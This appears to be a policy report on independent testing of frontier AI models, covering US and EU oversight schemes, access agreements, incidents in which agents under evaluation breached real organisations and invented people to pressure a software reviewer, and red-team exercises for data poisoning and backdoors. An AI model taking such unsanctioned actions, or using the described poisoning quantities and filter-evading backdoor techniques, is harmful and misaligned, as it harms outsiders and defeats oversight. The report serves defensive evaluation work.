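The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make reviews compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA each covered model and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. That protects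 companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA had too few staff to review it in time.

### Should someone else apply the benchmark?

FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the director's power, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark. But only the director makes the final decision, and no independent expert checks it.

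If the NSA designates a harmless model, the developer loses weeks for nothing. A dangerous model that the NSA overlooks may be released without the safeguards it needs. FAS also thinks secrecy will discourage developers from volunteering, because they can't see the tests or find out whether the NSA treats their competitors the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would leave the decision with the NSA director but have federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) run the tests. The Defense Department would assign each model to a suitable centre, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the developer would give the centre access directly. Staff would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full logs, and report for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls below it, or can't be classified.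 The NSA director would then have to decide with the centre's evidence on file.

The memo compares this to FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk. The comparison is useful, but cloud companies normally hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, whereas FFRDCs are government-funded and work under agreements that restrict outside work. FAS's version would therefore be more independent of industry than FedRAMP.

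An FFRDC working for the NSA would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centre, pay for the work and receive the report. A centre that repeatedly embarrassed the NSA might worry about getting more work. FAS concedes that these centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be a significant improvement. That seems right, since a written record by people outside the NSA would at least make a bad decision easier to challenge later. If Congress paid for Commerce to have its own FFRDC, the assessor would be more independent of the agency making the decision.

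The memo's rough estimate is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISSI's budget. FAS expects the centres to carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year, with 20 to 30 staff-years for testing and another 18 to 28 for secure computing and reports. That is 1 to 1.3 staff-years of testing per model. To finish that in 30 days, a centre would need 12 to 16 people working full-time on each model.

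FAS admits that involving another organisation would add time but doesn't estimate how much. If the Defense Department took five days to assign the work and the NSA director took five to read the report, the assessors would have only 20 of the 30 days left and would need 18 to 24 people to do the same job. The department could save time by signing the task orders and preparing the secure computers before a model arrives. Developers could also start earlier, since the order lets them ask about a model still under development, but the assessors would then have to check whether later training had changed the result.

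FAS decided against having CAISI run the tests, partly because CAISI has a small budget and sits outside the national security agencies. Congress could easily increase the budget, and that might cost less than creating a new assessment system. Being outside those agencies matters for classified tests of hacking, but much less for tests of ordinary jailbreaks.

FAS also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and without published rules it could go to well-connected companies instead of a small water utility that needs it more. FAS wants NIST to write the criteria after public consultation, at a cost of about $2.5 million.

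### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) calculations. Developers can check this figure before they start training, unlike the secret American threshold. But it is cruder, since a model trained with less computing may be better at hacking.

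The law requires the developer to test the model, and an internal red team could meet that requirement. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice are also expected to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents leave doubt about whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers.

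These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how they work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. That is close to CAISI's annual budget and much smaller than UK AISI's. The Commission also has no equivalent of the NSA, because EU countries keep their intelligence services under national control. It can compel a developer to give it access to a model but may have trouble finding people with the classified knowledge to test it properly.

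### Conflicts of interest

A private firm that earns half its income from one developer has a reason to go easy on that developer's models. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", as the Hindustan Times reports in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Anthropic and OpenAI both promote outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that these companies can restrict the evaluators' access or stop using them. FAS proposes giving the work to FFRDCs, which the companies can't pay. A sponsor that prefers private firms could charge developers a fee and choose the testers itself.

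Individual testers can have a stake as well. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Selling shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by future jobs. A researcher on £145,000 may hope for a much larger salary from the developer whose model they are testing. A ban on joining that company for a year afterwards would help, but it would make it harder to recruit people who already accept a large pay cut.

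Testers also depend on developers for access, because an unreleased model exists only on the developer's computers. A tester who criticises one model too openly may be refused access to the next. The US road-safety agency, by contrast, can crash a car and publish the result without the manufacturer's cooperation. The proposed remedy is a legal right of access, which the EU already has and Gottheimer's bill would create in the US.

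Developers that are legally required to let testers in may give them as little help as the law allows. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, says that companies respond to its findings by trying to fix the flaws and reporting back. A law could preserve most of this cooperation by leaving routine tests to voluntary agreements and reserving the right of access for developers that refuse.

Public money and legal powers don't protect a tester from its own government. Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on these systems, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wants officials to explain their decisions in public. Obernolte's bill would make CAISSI harder to abolish by establishing it in law, but that wouldn't by itself stop the White House from informally instructing CAISSI's staff. Congress could add a fixed term for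 the director and require CAISSI to send each result to the relevant committees on the same day as the White House. Committee members with clearance could read the secret results.

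## Arranging access and keeping tests contained

Testers need a written agreement with the developer even where the law gives them a right of access, because "access" could mean an afternoon with a chat window or a month with the weights. The agreement has to settle at least eight things, and leaving out any of them makes some findings impossible.

| Term | What to settle | What testers can't find out without it |
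|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which checkpoint testers get, and whether the developer will change it before release | Whether the results apply to the model the public gets |
| Safeguards on or off | A copy of each kind | How dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed, or whether they work at all |
| Black-box or white-box access | Which operations testers may perform on the model | Most well-hidden backdoors, and abilities that reappear after a little extra training |
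| Training records | Data sources, filtering rules, fine-tuning data and access logs | How tampering happened, and whether the model had practised on the test questions |
| Time | Working days with a model that stays the same | Anything that requires a new kind of test |
| Confidentiality | Who sees the questions and answers, and who may publish | Whether the model knows weapons secrets, since testers can't show a company classified questions |
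| Legal protection | Permission to break the terms of service, and who pays for accidents | Jailbreaks, if the developer can ban or sue anyone who tries one |
| Power to stop the test | Who can end it, how fast and on what grounds | How an agent behaves with realistic tools, because that test is reckless without an off switch |

### The CAISI agreements

The main American example is a set of agreements between CAISI and five developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five as every major US frontier developer, but that leaves out Meta.

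The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and testing afterwards can cover later changes or additions. Developers "frequently" supply copies with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where a government chemist could ask questions based on secret files. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

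In a March briefing, before the new agreements, NIST (2026) described two more terms of the arrangements CAISI already had with developers. CAISI shares its results confidentially to help improve safeguards and test methods, and developers waive their terms of service so that testers may jailbreak the models. Without a waiver, a tester who succeeded in jailbreaking a model could lose the account halfway through the work.

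According to the same briefing, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". Because the NSA has an interest in hacking tools, a developer could reasonably ask for a limit on what agencies may do with flaws in its model before it has fixed them. NIST's announcement doesn't mention such a limit.

The announcement also sets no minimum testing time and doesn't mention training records, white-box access, publication, payment for damage or the power to stop a test. The agreements may cover all of these, but an outsider who hears that CAISI tested a model and found nothing alarming can't tell whether its staff had two days or two months. The word "frequently" is also vague, because it doesn't specify who decides when the safeguards stay on.

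A test can still be black-box after the safeguards are removed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access as black-box if testers see only the model's answers and perhaps its written reasoning. All the access NIST has described in these two documents would fit that category, so it is a poor basis for searching for backdoors.

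Voluntary access can also disappear for political reasons. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 UK AISI was about to lose the chance to test new models from both companies. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed the request by 11 October. If the request had stood, the institute would have had to wait for each release and test the model as a customer, with the safeguards on.

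### How deep the access should go

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that testers need to see more than inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect the result. They also can't examine the system's components separately. If an assistant refuses to discuss nerve agents, they may be unable to tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. If it was the filter, a user could get the answer whenever the filter failed.

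With white-box access, a tester can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the model's answer, and use this to find jailbreaks much faster than by trial and error. Testers can also study the model's internal activity for signs of particular knowledge, or train the model a little more to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also want testers to have the training data, the code and the developer's own test results, so they can trace a problem to its source.

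*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues could accept most of this, since access that meets the minimum may still be insufficient. The main disagreement is over when the extra findings from deeper access justify the extra risk.

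Whether testers need deeper access depends partly on the results of black-box tests. A tester who gets a working recipe for a nerve agent has already shown that the product is dangerous and needs no deeper access to do so. White-box methods help most when a tester has failed after a week, because that failure shows little. But they can also make the product look more dangerous than it is, since extra training might bring out an ability that no customer could reach.

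Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest, black-box access with basic information, might suit a minor update. The middle level adds some internal data and more detailed records, and would suit a model significantly more capable than its predecessor. The highest combines white-box access with comprehensive records, and would suit a model whose release depends on the test results. But the developer has to choose a level before the tests have shown how capable the model is.

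Labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" are used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues say that training a model further on the testers' own data requires white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues put it in an intermediate "grey-box" category. Two parties could sign an agreement for grey-box access and expect different things, so it is safer for the agreement to name each permitted operation.

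Deep access is of little use to testers who don't have enough time to use it. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The 30 days allowed by Executive Order 14409 contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so that scheme would just meet the European minimum if a developer granted the full period. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model. Briefly repeating the most important tests on the final version would solve most of this problem.

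### Protecting both sides' secrets

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give testers access. Some grey-box access shows testers the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and even this can reveal the model's size and design. A tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A dishonest tester could use a copy of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. A list of successful jailbreaks would be useful to criminals if it leaked.

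Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. This is convincing for documents but less so for weights, because a leaked design detail reduces a company's lead somewhat, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights.

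For this reason, testers usually shouldn't receive the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers can run any program they like on the model but can't copy the weights. They say this permits every white-box technique they list. It seems the best default for a public programme. But if the developer's staff can watch the programs run, they can see the test questions, and the company could train its next model to pass.

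CAISI is working on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing with other people's confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research into evaluations where the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay secret. The agreement is for research, so it doesn't yet give CAISI a working system for its own tests.

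OpenMined has already tried the idea with Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, which works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer designed to keep their contents hidden even from its operator. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

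This is progress, although the claim to be first comes from the organisation that makes the software. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the testers still had to trust the technology to keep Google out. The pilot used only black-box testing, in which testers ask questions and read answers, so it doesn't show that white-box methods would work in an enclave. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. For now, the tools are most useful to testers who need to keep their questions secret, such as weapons laboratories.

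### When the test itself does damage

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. One of the models produced a malicious software package that ended up on 15 outside systems.

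Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive at the security company Mitiga. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other. The test machines were connected to the internet, but the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

The column counts roughly 30 cases, in training as well as testing, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal. The author believes the true total is above 80, but this is a personal tally by someone in the security business. The delays are more worrying than the totals. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after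 the breach.

Government testers had the same trouble. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July, using seven models and a simulated network. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers. They then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

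Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined. These percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates of misbehaviour, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so one bad run could lead to several more.

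The causes were mostly ordinary. To measure the models' full ability, UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* confirms that the agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs without the mistake. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

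Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

The British case casts doubt on some commentators' suspicion, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the developers' disclosures were a stunt to show off their products. The institute had no product to sell and had to admit its own mistakes.

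Cutting off the internet would protect outsiders but make tests less realistic. An agent in a sealed test has no strangers to try to deceive, so such a test might have missed the most important finding of the exercise. Testers could build a copy of a software-sharing site and have colleagues play its users, but a model might behave differently if it recognised the copy. UK AISI still isn't sure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It now plans to require a specific justification for internet access and to monitor evaluations live, which seems a sensible compromise for hacking tests. Most tests of chemistry knowledge or ordinary refusals don't need the internet.

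The incident also exposed a gap in testers' legal protection, because a developer can waive only its own terms of service. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and UK AISI had to help GitHub clean up. An agreement between a tester and a developer should therefore specify who compensates any outsider harmed by a test.

### What followed, and a checklist

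Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt protected outsiders but also prevented independent testers from looking for further problems. UK AISI stopped its related evaluations on the day of the alert and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets them out in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Operators should give agents only the access they need, watch them in real time, keep evidence that agents can't alter, and show that the controls work before restarting. They should also notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. According to The Vanguard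 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a test should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. This definition is too narrow for red-team tests. Suppose a red team plants a backdoor in a copy of a model, and the triggered model then damages a hospital's network. The model's actions would count as instructed, so this wouldn't be a control incident. A test agreement should use a broader definition that includes any effect on an outsider.

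Before a test starts, the person in charge should be able to confirm each of the following:

1. The developer has stated in writing which model version it is supplying, which safeguards are off and what testers may do with the model.
2. The testers, the developer and any contractor have checked on the actual machines what the agents can reach.
3. The agents can connect only to approved addresses, and someone has written down why the test needs each one.
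4. A person has completed the task by the intended route, using the same instructions that the agents will receive.
5. The instructions rule out contact with outsiders, and the technical controls would still protect outsiders if an agent ignored them.
6. Someone is watching the test live, with software that can block an action immediately, and the agents can't change the logs.
7. A named tester can stop every run without asking the developer, and has practised doing so.
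8. The agreement says who will tell an affected outsider, within how many hours, and who will pay for the damage.
9. A senior official with the power to cancel the test has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

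## Testing training data and the training process

A backdoored assistant can pass every ordinary test before release, because the backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Even testing with phrases similar to the trigger may not reveal it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger phrase. The models still mostly refused requests that ended with similar-looking phrases, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

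An attacker can make accidental discovery of a backdoor even less likely. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding assistant that writes insecure code only when it sees two triggers together, such as signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name. The developer's own tests probably wouldn't include both. An attacker can also design a backdoor to work only some of the time. If it works 20% of the time, a tester who happens to type the trigger three times still has a 51% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

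Fixing the bad behaviour that testers do find can make the problem worse. The 2024 sleeper-agent experiment included adversarial training, in which researchers provoke a model into misbehaving and then train it not to. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Testers therefore have a better chance of finding such behaviour if they start earlier and examine the training data, code and checkpoints as well as the finished model.

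### How to run the exercise

Banerjee and Aarne propose attacking a copy of the developer's training pipeline over several rounds. The red team starts with every advantage, including full access, a description of the defences and plenty of time, and the organisers remove some of these in each later round. The harmless poison in IFP's pilot can serve as the marker the blue team looks for. Neither proposal explains how the blue team should search or how to score the result. The best example to follow for both is TrojAI, a US government programme that hid backdoored models among clean ones and invited researchers to find them.

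An exercise that combines these ideas would have seven steps:

1. **Build the replica.** The developer copies its training code, its filters and a sample of its data to an isolated cluster. To save money, it trains a smaller model or continues from a checkpoint of an earlier run.
2. **Set the red team's access.** The organisers write down what the red team may see and change, and for how long.
3. **Plant the marker.** The red team tampers with the data or a checkpoint so that the model does something harmless but unmistakable. For example, the assistant might add the word "heron" to its code whenever it sees the name of a fictitious tax form. The red team gives the organisers a sealed description of what it did.
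4. **Finish the training.** The organisers complete the remaining stages, including post-training, and check that the marker still works. They also train several copies that nobody has tampered with.
5. **Search.** The blue team receives all the copies in random order, along with the records that the developer normally keeps. By a fixed date, it says how likely it thinks it is that each copy has a backdoor, and names the trigger if it can.
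6. **Reveal and score.** The organisers open the sealed description and compare it with the blue team's answers.
7. **Repeat with less access.** The red team tries again with fewer advantages.

The check in step 4 keeps the blue team from losing points for missing a marker that doesn't work. TrojAI's evaluators took the same precaution in a 2024 round on language models, accepting a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time.

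The clean copies matter because a blue team could otherwise get full marks by calling every model suspicious. Suppose five of ten copies have a backdoor, and the blue team accuses six copies, including four of those five. It has found 80% of the backdoors but also accused 40% of the clean models. A developer that had to investigate two of every five clean models would soon stop using the detector. The organisers should also record whether the filters or the staff caught the poisoned data before training began, because catching it then takes much less work than finding it afterwards.

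A sponsor could divide the exercise into four rounds:

| Round | What the red team gets | Likely weak point if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole pipeline, a description of the defences and three months | Controls on senior insiders |
| 2 | One engineer's account and one month | Controls on staff accounts |
| 3 | A data supplier's account and one month | Checks on outside suppliers |
| 4 | Only the ability to publish web pages | Filters for public data |

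Banerjee and Aarne want to find the minimum defences that let the blue team win reliably. If the red team succeeded in rounds 1 and 2 but failed in rounds 3 and 4, the developer should spend any additional money on securing staff accounts rather than on web filters. Each round needs several attempts, since one success could be luck. Each round also needs a new red team, because people who studied the defences in round 1 would still know them in round 4.

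Starting with the most access saves time on a replica, because the organisers can give the red team an account that a real attacker might spend months trying to steal.

The main weakness of testing on a replica is that it may not be realistic enough, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. On the real cluster, an engineer might approve an odd change because the project is behind schedule, but a replica has no such deadline pressure. The staff may also know that an exercise is under way and check changes more carefully than usual.

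Their doubts are greater for attacks on pre-training, because post-training may remove what the model learned from the poisoned data. Testing a small replica can't show whether it would, because a marker that disappears from the replica might still survive in the full-sized model. Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models, although those backdoors were not planted during pre-training.

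The developer can test one part of the real pipeline, the data filters, without these problems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend "canary testing", in which staff plant documents that the filters ought to catch. They suggest it for detecting sabotage of the filters, but a red team could also use it to measure how well the filters work. The team would write a few thousand poisoned documents, send them through the real filters, count how many get through and delete those before training. The test is cheap because nobody has to train a model. The organisers need a fingerprint of every planted document to check that they have removed them all.

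### How much poison is enough

The filter test is useful only if the sponsor knows how many poisoned documents would have to get through to be dangerous. The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

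The researchers measured success by how much more unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size exceeded 200 by the end of training, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

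Before this study, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, large models are easier targets, because their developers collect more text from more places and the attacker doesn't have to write more documents than for a small model.

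The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

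It's still unclear whether this holds for frontier models. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and a customer would notice it at once. A spy would prefer something like a subtle security flaw that appears only in the tax office's software, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. They also didn't put their poisoned pre-trained models through realistic post-training. When they continued to train the Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

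Other work has found mixed results on how well poisoning survives post-training. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four different aims. Three of the backdoors lasted through post-training, including one that made the model produce useless output and one that changed its beliefs. The jailbreak, probably the backdoor a criminal would want most, survived less well.

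Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per poisoned document in their filter calculation, but Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680. The table shows how much an attacker would have to plant under each assumption to get 250 documents into a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

| | Filter removes 99% of poison | Filter removes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to plant | 25,000 | 250,000 |
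| Tokens, at 1,150 per document | 29 million (0.000029% of the data) | 287 million (0.00029%) |
| Tokens, at 1,680 per document | 42 million (0.000042%) | 420 million (0.00042%) |

The difference in document length matters much less than the other assumptions. The calculation extrapolates to a model 385 times the size of the largest in the study, whose models covered only a 22-fold range of sizes. It also assumes that the attacker can get all the documents into the developer's collection, which may be feasible for a determined group. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training set. This is more than 900 times the share in the 99.9% example, although Wikipedia would make up less of a 100-trillion-token collection.

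The least realistic assumption is that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through. A filter should easily recognise a page that ends in hundreds of random word fragments, and if it can recognise one, it will probably catch nearly all of them. But an attacker who knows how the filter works might write 250 documents that all pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and divide the work on them so that no single employee understands the whole system. They concede that this slows the work and could make the filters worse.

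Secrecy may not help against the newest attacks. Banerjee and Aarne describe one called Phantom Transfer, which poisons post-training data. The researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what the backdoored model would do, but it still couldn't identify the poisoned examples. A filter might remove 99.9% of ordinary poisoned data but almost none of this kind, so the red team should report a separate figure for each type of poisoning.

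The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes good text. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of a 100-trillion-token collection would remove a trillion tokens, which could make the model less capable. Developers can always catch more poison by letting the filter reject more good text, so a figure for the poison caught means little unless the loss of good text is also reported.

### What TrojAI found

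TrojAI is the main publicly funded precedent for the blue team's search. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Teams from universities and companies wrote programs to detect backdoors, known in TrojAI as trojans. NIST and several research laboratories produced the models used to test these programs.

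By the end, the evaluators had trained 19,264 models for 27 sets of tests, and about half of the models contained a backdoor. They began with image classifiers and moved on to models that analysed text, steered simulated robots or recognised malicious software. The programme could start work on large language models when Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and it eventually tested models with up to 9 billion parameters.

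In most rounds, NIST published some of the models and revealed which ones had backdoors, so that the teams could develop their detectors. It kept another set hidden. Each team sent its detector to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models with no internet connection and no help from the researchers, then posted the score on a public website. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could use the scores to tune a detector to the hidden set without seeing it. NIST usually held back a third set to check for this.

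The main score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. NIST originally used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes, but switched because the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. The organisers of a training exercise could avoid this problem by using ROC-AUC from the start.

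In the April 2024 round on language models, four teams scored a perfect 1, but the round had only 12 hidden models and no third set, which makes the result less impressive. When the evaluators later ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. A real attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor, since a trigger that works one time in ten will still work often if thousands of people use the model.

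Weak backdoors weren't always hard to find. In an earlier round with models that answered questions about a text, the evaluators tested every team's submissions on weaker backdoors, and the typical score fell by less than 0.05. The detectors for large language models may have relied more on the strength of the backdoor, but 12 models are too few to be sure.

The teams mostly used two methods:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models, especially when the team had similar clean models for comparison, but became much less effective as models grew.
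- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from suspicious behaviour to find an input that causes it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it probably the most successful method overall, particularly on the larger models.

Both methods produced false alarms, partly because clean models can have weaknesses very like backdoors. If most of the cows in an image classifier's training data are in fields, the classifier may learn to associate grass with cows. An attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. In a training exercise, the blue team might find a real weakness of this kind and lose points because it wasn't the marker. The organisers should record these weaknesses separately, since the developer will want to fix them too.

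The choice of marker can also make a blue team look better than it is. In a separate study of 40 language models, the evaluators looked for signs of an active backdoor in the models' internal activity. Their average score was nearly perfect, at 0.998, when the models had been trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. An exercise that used only immediate responses would therefore probably exaggerate how well the developer could detect tampering. The evaluators also already knew the triggers, so this method would work better for detecting when a known backdoor is active than for finding a new one.

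Hiring more than one blue team may help. The evaluators got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining several from the same team, although combining detectors helped less consistently on the third set of models. Detectors were also sensitive to details of how the evaluators had trained each model, such as the number of passes through the data. A sponsor therefore shouldn't assume that a detector that scores well on TrojAI's models will work on another developer's.

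Reese and colleagues call language models "an unsolved security challenge". They say that the number of possible inputs, and triggers as subtle as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete. They cite one technique that can set off a backdoor whenever the conversation turns to a topic such as computer science, so there is no fixed phrase to find. The models in the round with four perfect scores were some of the easiest cases, because their triggers and responses were fixed phrases.

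IFP says that TrojAI addressed exactly the right problem, but on too small a scale and without working closely with frontier developers. The final report largely supports this, listing larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps. TrojAI also assumed that a customer had received a finished model from somebody else and couldn't see how it was made, so it did little work on finding poisoned data. It is a good precedent for step 5 of the exercise, but offers much less guidance on testing filters, staff accounts or checkpoints.

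A developer's blue team would have a big advantage over the customer TrojAI had in mind, because it can compare the model with earlier versions. TrojAI's evaluators made all their backdoored language models by fine-tuning a single public model. Reese and colleagues say that this shared clean original made detection significantly easier, because a detector could focus on what had changed. A developer that keeps its checkpoints can make the same comparison before and after post-training. This won't help if the pre-training data was poisoned, because the earlier checkpoint would have the backdoor too.

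### What each stage needs

The blue team can use these advantages only if the developer has kept the right records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the following.

| Stage | What to keep | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Each document's address and date; every filter and change applied to it | How much planted poison gets through |
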